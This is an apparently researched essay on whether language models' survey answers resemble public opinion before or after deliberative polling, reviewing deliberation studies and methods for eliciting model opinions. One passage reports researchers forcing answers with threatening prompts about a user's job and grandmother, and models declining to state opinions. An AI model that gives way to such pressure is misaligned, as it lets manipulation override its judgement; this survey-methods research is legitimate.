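# Do language models' opinions resemble public opinion before or after deliberation?

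## What is a deliberative poll, and what is being asked about language models?

A deliberative poll is an opinion survey that the same people answer twice, with a period of study and discussion in between. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens on a set of policy questions. They then send the participants balanced briefing papers, bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and give them the same survey again. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, originated the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

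A deliberative poll measures public opinion on each question twice, before and after participants discuss the issues. Researchers have for some years put survey questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and checked how closely the answers match public opinion. They mostly compare the models with ordinary polls, in which people answer without preparation, so they measure closeness to opinion before deliberation. Few have tested whether the models' answers are closer to opinion after deliberation.

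### From the first survey to the last

The case for deliberative polling starts with the complaint that people answer ordinary polls even on issues they may know little about beyond a headline. In an electorate of millions, one person's opinion has almost no effect on policy, so most people have little reason to spend an evening on the details of a tax proposal. The economist Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance".

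America in One Room, a national event held in the United States in September 2019, followed the full procedure. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited registered voters from its standing, nationally representative panel. Briefing papers gave arguments for and against 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. An advisory committee of people with opposing views checked the papers for balance and accuracy. The voters answered the first survey before they saw the papers, so up to that point the event differed little from a normal poll.

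The participants then spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas. Organisers randomly assigned them to moderated groups of about 13, which stayed together throughout. Group discussions alternated with plenary sessions, each lasting 90 minutes, and in the plenaries participants questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Just before leaving, everyone rated every proposal again on the same scale, from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor"), with 5 as the neutral midpoint.

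Participants in a deliberative poll fill in the last survey confidentially and don't have to reach agreement, whereas a citizens' jury or citizens' assembly works towards a shared recommendation. Researchers can therefore compare each person's first and last answers and see whether a consensus has formed.

People's opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a news story in the same fortnight. Where the budget allows, organisers therefore recruit a control group, which answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion. For America in One Room, NORC drew the control group as a separate sample from the same panel. For a 2023 event on chatbots, the polling firm YouGov first asked people whether they would like to take part, then invited some of those who said yes and used the others as controls. Both of YouGov's groups wanted to take part, so eagerness cannot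 explain a difference between them.

Later events moved online. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), a paper on a 2021 poll about climate policy, describes the software that replaced the human moderator. It queues speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who have stayed silent, and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It leaves some decisions to the group. For example, participants vote on whether they have covered a proposal well enough to move on.

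### What the last survey stands for

Fishkin designed the method to show what the public would think about an issue under good conditions, with time, sound information and exposure to people who disagree. The final survey does not forecast public opinion, and nobody expects the wider public to go through the same weekend.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has objected to giving such results authority over everyone else. If participants change their minds, many people who stayed at home will disagree with the outcome and will not feel that it represents them. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* answers that organisers drew the sample from a population that includes the people at home, so the result still represents what they would think if they had the same opportunity. How convincing this is depends on how good the conditions for deliberation were, and the paper concedes that these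 need constant checking.

Ten months after Dallas, participants' policy views had drifted a good way back towards where they started. The hypothetical reading also explains why this finding does not much trouble Fishkin and colleagues, who reported it. They argue that public consultation should rely on the judgement people reach while the issues are fresh and they have just engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual company and media. This seems right to me for consultation, though it means that the survey taken at the end of deliberation describes a state few citizens are ever in.

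Using the last survey as a standard requires some further assumptions. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) names two of them. One is that opinions changed mainly because of information, reflection and discussion, rather than, for example, a dominant speaker. The other is that a different random sample would not have moved in a dramatically different way. A third assumption is that the people who take part are representative of the public. Of the people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 chatbot event, 9.4% took part. Weighting can correct for their age or education, but it cannot fully correct for their willingness to give up a weekend to discuss policy.

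### The polls that recur in the research

Studies of language models draw on a handful of events, most of them run with Fishkin's group at Stanford.

| Poll | When and where | Deliberators | Others surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin-Kori 5 and 6 | September–October 2017, final forum in Cheonan, South Korea | 471 | about 20,000 in the first round |
| America in One Room | 19–22 September 2019, Dallas | 523 or 526 | 844 controls |
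| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | September 2021, online, United States | 962 | 661 controls |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | June 2023, online, United States | 582 | a control group |
| Meta Community Forum on chatbots | 28–29 October 2023, online, four countries | 1,545 | 1,108 controls |

Papers disagree about two entries. In Dallas, 526 people took part but three did not complete the exit survey, so some papers give the sample as 526, while others and NORC's *America in One Room* page give it as 523. Some papers date the Democratic Reform poll to 2022, but the organisers' press release, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023), dates it to June 2023.

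The Meta forum dealt with how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should tell users that they are bots and how humanlike they should be. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 38 proposals that people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed in their own languages. YouGov recruited each national sample independently from panels that people join by choice, and Chang and colleagues advise reading the forum as four separate polls. The American poll had 393 participants.

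Shin-Kori differs most from the rest. President Moon Jae-in had halted work on two half-finished nuclear reactors and, after an outcry, handed the decision to a public process run by a government committee. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) describes four rounds of surveys, beginning with phone interviews of about 20,000 people. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation exercises, 5,981 of them were interested in taking part, and the committee chose 500. The participants had a month rather than a weekend. Before meeting for three days in October, they received eleven video lectures and a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter from each camp, and the chapter order was reversed in half the copies. Many complained afterwards that the hour-long group sessions were too short for nine or ten people to be heard.

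The Korean case also shows that "before deliberation" can be ambiguous. The panel answered one survey at recruitment and another at the start of the final forum, when members had already had the sourcebook for two weeks. Fishkin and Luskin describe a similar arrangement in the Tomorrow's Europe poll, where participants filled in an extra questionnaire on arrival. A model's answers could match the results of one of these early surveys but not the other.

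### How researchers survey a language model

To ask a model a survey question, a researcher writes the question and the permitted answers into a prompt and restricts the form of the reply. Wali and Tayyab (2026) used the Dallas data in *Before You Poll with LLMs* and accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 10. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used Korean surveys in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* and had models choose between two positions. They wrote the positions as plain sentences without letters or scales and shuffled their order, because the labelling and order of the options can change models' answers.

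A model's *default answer* is its reply when the prompt gives it no one to imitate. A *persona answer* is its reply when told to respond as a person with stated characteristics. Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each of the 526 participants in Dallas from 13 attributes, including party, age, race, education, income and state.

Whether a model answers by default or as a persona can reverse a result. On a question about climate strategy, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, picked one of the two positions 1% of the time by default and 19% of the time when told only that it was a Korean citizen. It picked that position 89% of the time when given personas with four demographic attributes each, and 97% of the time when given personas with full life stories. In the actual survey, 70% of Koreans picked it. On a question about work and family, the model chose the same position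 every time under all four prompts, while 61% of the public chose it. Findings about default answers therefore can't be assumed to hold for persona answers, or vice versa, without a test.

Measuring change is also more complicated in a model. In Dallas, the same people answered the questions before and after a weekend of discussion. Wali and Tayyab asked each persona the question once without the briefing and once with it, and never showed the model its earlier answer. Their justification is that the human participants did not see their earlier answers either. But the "change" they measure is a difference between the replies to two prompts, and in their main experiment the persona reads the briefing without discussing it with anyone.

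### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Participants in a deliberative poll rate proposals such as raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour. A researcher can combine a language model with a deliberative poll on that proposal in three ways.

**Where do a model's own answers lie?** The researcher asks the model to rate the proposal without assigning it a persona, then compares the rating with the public's answers from the first and last surveys. Nobody's opinion changes during the test. The section "Do a model's own answers lie nearer the first survey or the last?" presents the evidence, using the distance measures explained just before it. "Do models connect reasons to policy choices as deliberators do?" extends the comparison to the reasons behind the positions, and "What would a deliberated reference change about existing alignment scores?" covers what would follow for scores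 already published.

**Do simulated participants change as real ones did?** The model plays a particular voter, such as a retired Republican in Texas, and rates the proposal before and after reading the briefing. The researcher then compares the change in its ratings with the change in the real participants' ratings. Wali and Tayyab ran this test, and Jang and colleagues ran a version in which agents built from Shin-Kori respondents also talked to one another. Their results are in "When models play real participants, do they match the survey before, the survey after, or neither?"

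**Do people who talk to a model change their opinions as deliberators do?** Here the opinions are people's. They rate a proposal, chat with a model about it and rate it again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did this in *DeliberationBench* with 4,088 Americans, six models and 65 proposals from the four American samples in the table above, and compared the average shifts with those in the original polls. "Do conversations with models move people the way deliberation does?" covers that experiment.

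Success on one of these tests does not imply success on another. A model's default rating of the $20 wage might match where deliberators ended up, yet its rating might not change at all after the briefing when it plays the Texan. It might rate the wage at 9 and still present both sides so evenly that the person it is talking to settles on 4. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar shifts in opinion need not have similar causes.

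The distinction matters most for a model's own answers, because there is the least direct evidence about them. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared models' default answers with both the first and last surveys of the same poll. The conversation experiments could show that a model moves people towards the last survey, but inferring that the model's own answers are close to that survey requires assuming that models pull people towards their own positions. People could also move because they learned relevant facts from the chat.

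## How do people's opinions change when they deliberate?

Polls support, to different degrees, the common beliefs that deliberation makes people more moderate, brings them into agreement and gets them to attend to the facts. On some questions, the polls show the opposite. A model that resembled the public after deliberation would have to show whichever of these traits people actually acquire. Nearly all of the evidence should be read with caution because Fishkin or his Stanford colleagues co-wrote almost every study discussed here.

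### How far people moderate

America in One Room, the 2019 event in Dallas, gives the clearest before-and-after figures. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) picked the 26 of 47 proposals on which the parties started furthest apart. A proposal qualified if at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale (0 or 10) and at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and if most members of each party who took a side leaned toward their party's end.

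The table shows six of the 26, with each party's average rating in the first survey and the last.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | left |
| Keep DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | left |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15% | 2.50 → 1.57 | 5.77 → 3.45 | left |
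| Give every newborn a government-funded bond to use from age 18 ("baby bonds") | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | right |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | right |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare, the public health insurance programme | 7.39 → 6.41 | 3.48 → 3.04 | right |

Some of these shifts were very large for one weekend, while the control group's opinions barely changed. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Republican support for DACA rose from 36% to 61%. Democratic support for baby bonds fell from 62% to 21%, and for a $15 minimum wage from 82% to 59%.

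Fishkin and colleagues attribute the rightward shifts to Democrats' worries about cost, given the national debt, and about a single national wage that ignores local differences. On immigration, the sample included only registered voters and so no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about the situation of their undocumented relatives or acquaintances. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them.

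The gap between the parties narrowed significantly on 19 of the 26 proposals. One was rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, which Republicans went from opposing to supporting while Democrats' support grew. Compared with the control group, the change was significant on 20.

"Moderation" describes the change in the distance between the parties better than the change in people's opinions, because the two parties usually moved in the same direction. They did so in every row of the table. Across all 26 proposals, both parties' averages moved in the Democratic direction on 14 and in the Republican direction on 5. The two averages moved towards each other from opposite ends on only six. Many of the individual movements are small, and some are within sampling error. Democrats left Dallas more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, and Republicans left more opposed to baby bonds.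 In both cases the gap narrowed because the other party moved further in the same direction. A model that rated every proposal 5 would therefore look moderate but miss where most of these averages ended up.

People who began at 0 or 10 changed their ratings a lot. In the last survey, Democrats who had given baby bonds a 10 rated them 4.56 on average, and Republicans who had given the trade agreement a 0 rated it 5.05. The extremes came closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would have happened without deliberation, because a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or go down, and people rarely give the same number twice. But the extremes moved significantly more among participants than in the control group on every proposal. Still, the participants had all agreed to spend a weekend in Dallas talking about politics, and people willing to do that may also be readier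 to change their minds.

Participants also felt warmer towards the opposing party. On a "thermometer" scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings stayed flat.

These results differ from what much earlier research would predict. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a "law of group polarization", which holds that discussion pushes a group further towards the side it already leans to, because members hear mostly arguments for that side and adjust their views to fit in with their peers. Psychologists who study motivated reasoning have found that partisans look for flaws in arguments they dislike and accept arguments they like without scrutiny. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll's mixed groups, balanced briefings and confidential surveys block these mechanisms. Moderators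 also raise arguments that nobody has offered, and they never ask for a show of hands. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

The Dallas results fit that reply. They can't show which feature of the format mattered, because the organisers applied all of them at once.

### Whether discussion groups come to agree

Two parties can move closer together while the people in any one discussion group disagree as much as before. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined discussion groups by pooling 21 deliberative polls from the United States, Britain, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls contained 372 small groups with 5,736 members. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

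For each pair they measured three changes that critics of deliberation worry about:

- **Homogenisation** is a fall in the standard deviation of the group's answers, so that members end up closer together.
- **Polarisation** is a move of the group's average away from the midpoint, towards the extreme it was already nearer.
- **Domination** is a move of the group's average towards the starting views of its more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off.

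Homogenisation occurred in 59.5% of pairs, but it was very weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation fell by 0.013 on average. Luskin and colleagues illustrate how small this is with a group of 20 whose answers are widely spread. If one member moves from 0.2 to 0.3, another from 1 to 0.9, and everybody else stays put, the standard deviation falls by 0.015.

Polarisation occurred in 45.4% of pairs, so groups moved towards the midpoint slightly more often than away from it, though again by very little. Domination occurred in 44.7% to 48.5% of pairs, depending on which kind of advantage the researchers considered. This partly answers the worry that a dominant speaker, and not the arguments, produced the results of the last survey. However, the measure tracks social categories, so it could miss a single persuasive member who swung a group but was neither rich nor male.

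On the 0–10 scale used in Dallas, the average participant's answer moved by the equivalent of about 2 points, while the average group's mean moved by about 0.9. Much of the individual movement cancelled out because some members of a group moved up while others moved down.

Luskin and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that participants were weighing the merits. They argue that social pressure should produce all three changes regularly and strongly, while weighing the arguments should produce them about half the time, because it corrects the distortions people brought with them, which run in both directions. But chance would also produce an even split, because people answer somewhat differently every time they take a survey, and this shifts the average of a group of 15. Luskin and colleagues point to the size of the opinion shifts in reply, but they don't compare those shifts with a control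 group's. Their data are strong evidence against regular conformity but weaker evidence that participants were weighing the merits.

Luskin and colleagues accept that formats other than deliberative polling sometimes produce strong homogenisation and polarisation. They blame this on asking participants for a joint decision, letting them vote in public along the way, and recruiting participants who are too alike. A 2023 review of eighty papers by Caluwaerts and colleagues found that roughly as many reported rising as falling polarisation. Whether participants reach agreement seems to depend heavily on whether the organisers ask them to.

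So deliberative polls show a modest tendency towards agreement. When Hewitt and colleagues pool the American polls, they do find that both the spread of opinion and the partisan gap fall, a calculation covered in "Do conversations with models move people the way deliberation does?".

### Who agrees with whom

The average and spread of a group's opinions can stay the same even when individuals change their minds. Suppose half of a group favours a proposal, half opposes it, and everyone switches sides during the weekend. The first and last surveys would show the same overall results. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling "opinion mixing" and argue that it distinguishes real reconsideration from a group whose opinions merely shift together.

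They measure it with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of respondents and asks whether the two are in the same order in both surveys:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs that kept their order and D is the number that swapped. A tau of 1 means that nobody changed position relative to anybody else, even if everyone moved three points to the left. A tau of 0 means that you can't predict the order in the last survey from the order in the first.

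Goyal and colleagues applied it to two online polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll covered safety and governance in the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual worlds, and had 6,342 deliberators in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. The other poll, the 2023 forum on chatbots, had 1,529 deliberators and 1,094 controls who completed both surveys.

| | 2022, deliberators | 2022, controls | 2023, deliberators | 2023, controls |
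|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Kendall's tau | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Deliberators had a lower tau than controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, but the difference was small. In 2022, deliberators had a tau of 0.248, which means that about 38% of pairs swapped order, and controls had a tau of 0.296, which means that about 35% did. In 2023, about 34% of pairs swapped order among deliberators and about 31% among controls. Most of the reordering also occurred among controls, who only answered the same survey twice.

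Variance, which measures disagreement, changed less consistently. Among the controls it fell on nearly every question. Answering a survey a second time apparently reduces disagreement by itself, perhaps because people reconsider answers they first gave without much thought. Among the deliberators in 2022, variance rose on 28 questions and fell on 43, and the typical fall was smaller than the controls'. In 2023 deliberators converged more than controls did, and their variance fell by more than a tenth on 20 of 44 questions. So discussion brought people closer together on some subjects and moved them further apart on others. Part of the slight homogenisation in the 21 pooled polls may also come from asking people twice.

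The bottom row shows how people with extreme views changed, measured by mean reversion, the tendency of high first answers to fall and low ones to rise, expressed as a correlation. If everybody answered at random both times, it would be about 0.71, because a random answer that follows a 10 is nearly always lower. Mean reversion was higher among deliberators than controls, by a median of 0.019 across the 2022 questions and 0.048 across the 2023 ones, so deliberation softened extreme views slightly more than re-surveying did in both polls. People with extreme views moved much more in Dallas, where the topics were partisan and participants spent a weekend together in person.

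Goyal and colleagues interpret mixing as a sign that people engaged with the arguments. The comparison with controls rules out ordinary inconsistency as the explanation, but a weekend of new considerations could also lower tau by making people's answers less stable without making them better reasoned. Because mixing concerns individuals, researchers can't detect it from a model's default answer to a question and can test for it only by having a model play many different participants.

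### What people learn, and what changes their minds

Participants seem to learn from deliberating. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) ran a nationwide poll in Tanzania after the country discovered large gas reserves, and those who deliberated knew measurably more about the gas sector by the end (*How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*). Fishkin and colleagues also recorded knowledge gains in Dallas.

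People also become more willing to take a position. In the 2022 Meta poll, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among deliberators and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. In 2023, it fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among deliberators and barely changed among controls. Deliberation in citizen forums can also strengthen the link between people's reasons and their policy rankings, which is covered in the section "Do models connect reasons to policy choices as deliberators do?"

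The 2021 climate poll offers suggestive evidence that facts drive the shifts. Participants rated their agreement with four statements about climate change, and agreement rose most among those who began with the most conservative views on climate policy. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that people whose belief in the statements or worry about the environment grew also moved further towards climate action, and that this connection was stronger among participants than among controls. But the statements measure how far a person believes that climate change is a problem, so a higher score may reflect persuasion as much as learning. Everyone also reported their beliefs and their policy views in the same final survey, so someone who had come to support a carbon policy for other reasons might then have agreed more readily with statements that support it.

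Participants learn from their invitation that their opinion counts, receive a briefing, talk with strangers for hours, and have access to experts. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) tried to separate the effects of these experiences in a 2002 poll around New Haven, Connecticut. Its 133 participants considered two local issues, airport expansion and whether towns should share property tax revenue from new commercial developments. Over the previous year, the region's most popular daily paper had covered the airport expansion in 74 articles and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

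All participants received briefings on both issues. The researchers randomly chose which groups would discuss the airport first and which would discuss revenue sharing first, then surveyed everyone after the first session. By then, half the participants had read about revenue sharing, travelled to the event and chatted with other attendees, but had not formally discussed the issue. According to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, these people's views on revenue sharing had not changed at all, while the views of those who had discussed it had changed dramatically. Discussion had a smaller effect on views about the airport, probably because people had already heard the arguments.

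The experiment makes it unlikely that the invitation, the reading or the casual conversation caused the change. It can't fully separate the effect of discussion from the effect of information, because each session combined a small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, and participants may have learned the facts that changed their minds from the panel. It is also one small study, and its strong result comes from a single unfamiliar issue.

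The Tanzanian experiment tested the briefing more directly, and on a national scale. Some people received only the information, while others received it and also deliberated. Birdsall and colleagues found no significant effect of information alone. Deliberation raised support for selling the gas and for spending on social services over infrastructure, and it lowered support for energy subsidies and for handing the revenue to citizens as cash. A later paper on the same experiment, *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* by Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, also attributes the effects to deliberation itself, and finds no sign that particular facilitators or fellow group members produced them. The earlier account reports no change in the balance between saving and spending the revenue, whereas the later one reports that deliberation reinforced an already strong preference for spending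 it quickly.

Wali and Tayyab's simulated voters read a briefing but had no discussion. In the New Haven and Tanzania experiments, real people treated this way hardly changed their minds. A simulated voter that moves a long way after reading a briefing may therefore match the size of the shift among people who deliberate, but not how people respond to a briefing alone.

Goyal and colleagues found that groups' opinions shifted in the direction of what their members said. They used OpenAI models to code 6,232 statements from the transcripts of 116 groups in Shaping Our Future, a 2021 poll of 617 people recruited with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions. They scored each statement on whether it supported or opposed the proposal (from 0 to 2), how well the speaker justified the point, and whether it added anything new. If the average statement in one group was one point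 more supportive than in another, opinion in the first group shifted 1.6 points more toward support on the 0–10 scale. Participants who never spoke on the topic also shifted, by 1.2 points for the same difference, so some of the change was associated with hearing the arguments without speaking.

This link was stronger for better-justified statements but not for more novel ones. Each extra point of justification, on a five-point scale, added about 0.5 to the 1.6. Goyal and colleagues conclude that organisers should encourage people to give good reasons rather than new information. That goes somewhat beyond their measurements. They scored a statement as justified if it contained examples or anecdotes, whether or not it was true, and the participants already had most of the relevant information from the briefing. The analysis is also observational, as they acknowledge, and someone the briefing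 had already persuaded would both speak in favour and give a higher rating afterwards. The coding is noisy too. When four people labelled a sample of 40 statements for support or opposition, all four agreed on only 37.5% of them, although the model matched their consensus about as well as any one of them did.

The experimental evidence suggests that discussion, including the expert panels, is the main cause of opinion shifts. The role of facts in the discussion is much less certain. People leave knowing more, and information without discussion changes opinions little, but none of these studies varied the accuracy or quantity of the facts while keeping the conversation the same.

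### What holds from topic to topic

Three effects of deliberation seem fairly dependable. People's opinions shift slightly on nearly every question, fewer people say they have no opinion, and parties that start far apart usually move closer together. The parties moved closer both in Dallas and in the online climate poll, where 22 of the 27 most polarised questions changed significantly compared with the control group.

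How much party gaps narrow depends on how far apart people were to begin with. Democrats and Republicans moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 Dallas proposals without extreme partisan division. Fishkin and colleagues expected roughly this, because they think that partisans moderate when they hear a case they had never seriously considered, and that there are fewer such cases on less divided issues.

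People's opinions tend to shift more on less familiar issues. J-PAL notes that the New Haven poll and other deliberative polls produced larger changes on issues that had received less attention. In Dallas, support among Democrats fell most for baby bonds, which fewer voters had probably thought about than the minimum wage, though Fishkin and colleagues did not test whether familiarity explains the difference.

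The direction of change varies most. In the 2021 climate poll, participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. The shifts did not follow party lines neatly. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants, while most Republicans stayed wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. In Tanzania, deliberators moved towards what Sandefur and colleagues call economically orthodox measures. In Dallas, one group of people made large shifts in both directions within one weekend, which makes that poll especially useful for comparison with a model. On the climate questions, a model that simply leaned left would come close to the last survey without otherwise resembling people who had deliberated. On baby bonds and the $15 wage, the same leaning would put it closer to the first survey, because participants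 moved right.

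## How can a model's distance from the two surveys be measured?

Comparing a model with a deliberative poll requires three numbers for each question: the average answer in the first survey, the average in the last, and the model's answer. Researchers can use sampling theory to judge how far to trust the first two, but the model's answer depends heavily on how they ask. The gap between the surveys is also usually small. In the 21 polls that Luskin and colleagues pooled, the average discussion group's mean moved by about 0.9 points on a 0–10 scale. If a different way of asking shifts the model's answer by two points, it can therefore change which survey the model appears to match.

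### Getting an answer out of a model

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token before picking one. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and recorded the probability each model gave to "A", "B", "C" and so on as the start of its reply. Rescaled to add up to one, these probabilities form a distribution that researchers can compare with the distribution of human answers.

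Other methods use the text of the reply. A researcher can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, ask it to state a percentage for each option, or let it write freely and sort the replies with a classifier. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models produced 32 million answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany.

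Token probabilities gave the least stable answers. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in full or with letters, in the original order or reversed, and measured how well a model's answers agreed across these versions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Among the largest models, the score was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 for choosing one option in a fixed format, and 0.76 for classifying free text. Letting a model reason before it chose did not consistently bring its answers closer to people's. The models answered as personas in all these tests, so the ranking of methods might not hold for default answers.

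Repeated sampling has a different weakness, because a model tends to give the same answer every time. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 84 policy questions. For each of 20 demographic groups, the model either answered 20 times as a member of the group or stated once what percentage of the group would give each answer. The standard deviation of the repeated answers was on average 0.42 lower than that of the human answers. The standard deviation of the stated distributions was 0.04 too high, and in 77% of cases they were closer overall to the human distributions than the repeated answers were.

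But a model asked for percentages, such as the share of conservatives who support a policy, is predicting public opinion. A good prediction of an ordinary poll will be close to the first survey, whatever rating the model itself would give the policy. Researchers who want the model's default answer have to ask for its rating, repeat the question, and accept that the ratings will hardly vary.

Models don't always give a rating. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. When not told to choose an answer, four of the models never gave a valid one, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 76%. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid replies, the model stressed that it could not express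 an opinion. In 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and six were plain refusals.

Most earlier studies had avoided this by ordering the model to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful orders, the strongest of which claimed that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Different orders worked on different models. They also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write blog posts and opinion pieces about the statements. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

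A model could therefore be closer to one survey when it has to choose a rating and closer to the other when it writes freely. Forced ratings are easier to compare with a deliberative poll because participants answered in the same format. Free text is closer to what users read, so it matters more for questions about influence. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests free text with 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, all drawn from real conversations with chatbots. A classifier rates each text on a five-point scale from wholly positive to wholly negative. It sometimes confuses "wholly" with "mostly" but almost never mistakes support for opposition. The scale can detect a slant but is too coarse to measure most opinion shifts. For example, Democrats' average rating of a $15 minimum wage fell from 8.31 to 6.34 in Dallas, and a "mostly positive" text could correspond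 to either figure.

Refusals need separate treatment, because scoring each one as a 5 on a 0–10 scale would make a model that won't answer look moderate. Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the distance calculation and compared refusal rates separately, which seems best for deliberative polls too. "No opinion" answers became rarer among deliberators in both Meta polls, so a model that often declines to answer is, in this respect, more like the public before deliberation.

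### Option order and wording

The order and labelling of the options can matter more than the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which covers people's circumstances. The models tended to favour particular labels, such as "A", regardless of the answer attached. When the researchers averaged each model's token probabilities over different orders of the options, models without further training to follow instructions had probabilities spread almost evenly across the options on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no.

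Census questions are an odd test because a model has no sex or health insurance to report. But the researchers found a related pattern in opinion surveys, where the averaged answers best matched the groups with the most evenly spread opinions.

Recent evidence on option order is mixed:

- *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models from four open-weight families, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Changing the order of options cut the average consistency of answers to 0.407, while paraphrasing cut it only to 0.913. For all but Qwen, order did the most damage on questions about politics and values.
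- *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for a small model, Phi-3-mini, and its average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0–10 scale that would be two points, about twice the average group shift in the 21 pooled polls.
- *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, found that reversing the options moved the average score across models by only 0.03. The models' scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93.
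- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked recent models the same questions 33 times, 21 in one order and 12 in the other. In 82.7% of cases, a model gave the same answer every time. The exception was GPT-5-mini, whose answers moved by up to 23 percentage points with the order of the options.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the models, since the largest effects are in small or open-weight ones. Part comes from differences in what the studies averaged. A model's answers to individual questions can flip in both directions and leave its overall score unchanged, which would be consistent with *AuAu*. Stable averages are not enough for a comparison with a deliberative poll, because opinion shifts differently on each question.

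The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. Röttger and colleagues found that trivial rephrasing led GPT-3.5, an older model, to give contradictory answers on 23 of 62 statements. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports systematic differences between equivalent wordings when models answer as personas, and proposes a statistical test that allows for them. To measure a model's default answer, researchers can ask each question in several wordings, reverse the options half the time, average the ratings, and report their spread. If the ratings spread over more than the distance between the two surveys, the model can't be placed relative to them on that question.

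Researchers also need to record the exact version of a model. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, used the same prompts to ask three successive versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo how harmful various claims would be to particular groups. On claims about illegal immigration, the average rating from a neutral standpoint changed by 1.82 points between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions.

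### The representativeness score

Santurkar and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers using the Wasserstein distance. If each answer option has a pile of earth as high as its share of the answers, this is the smallest average distance the earth must move along the scale to turn one distribution's piles into the other's.

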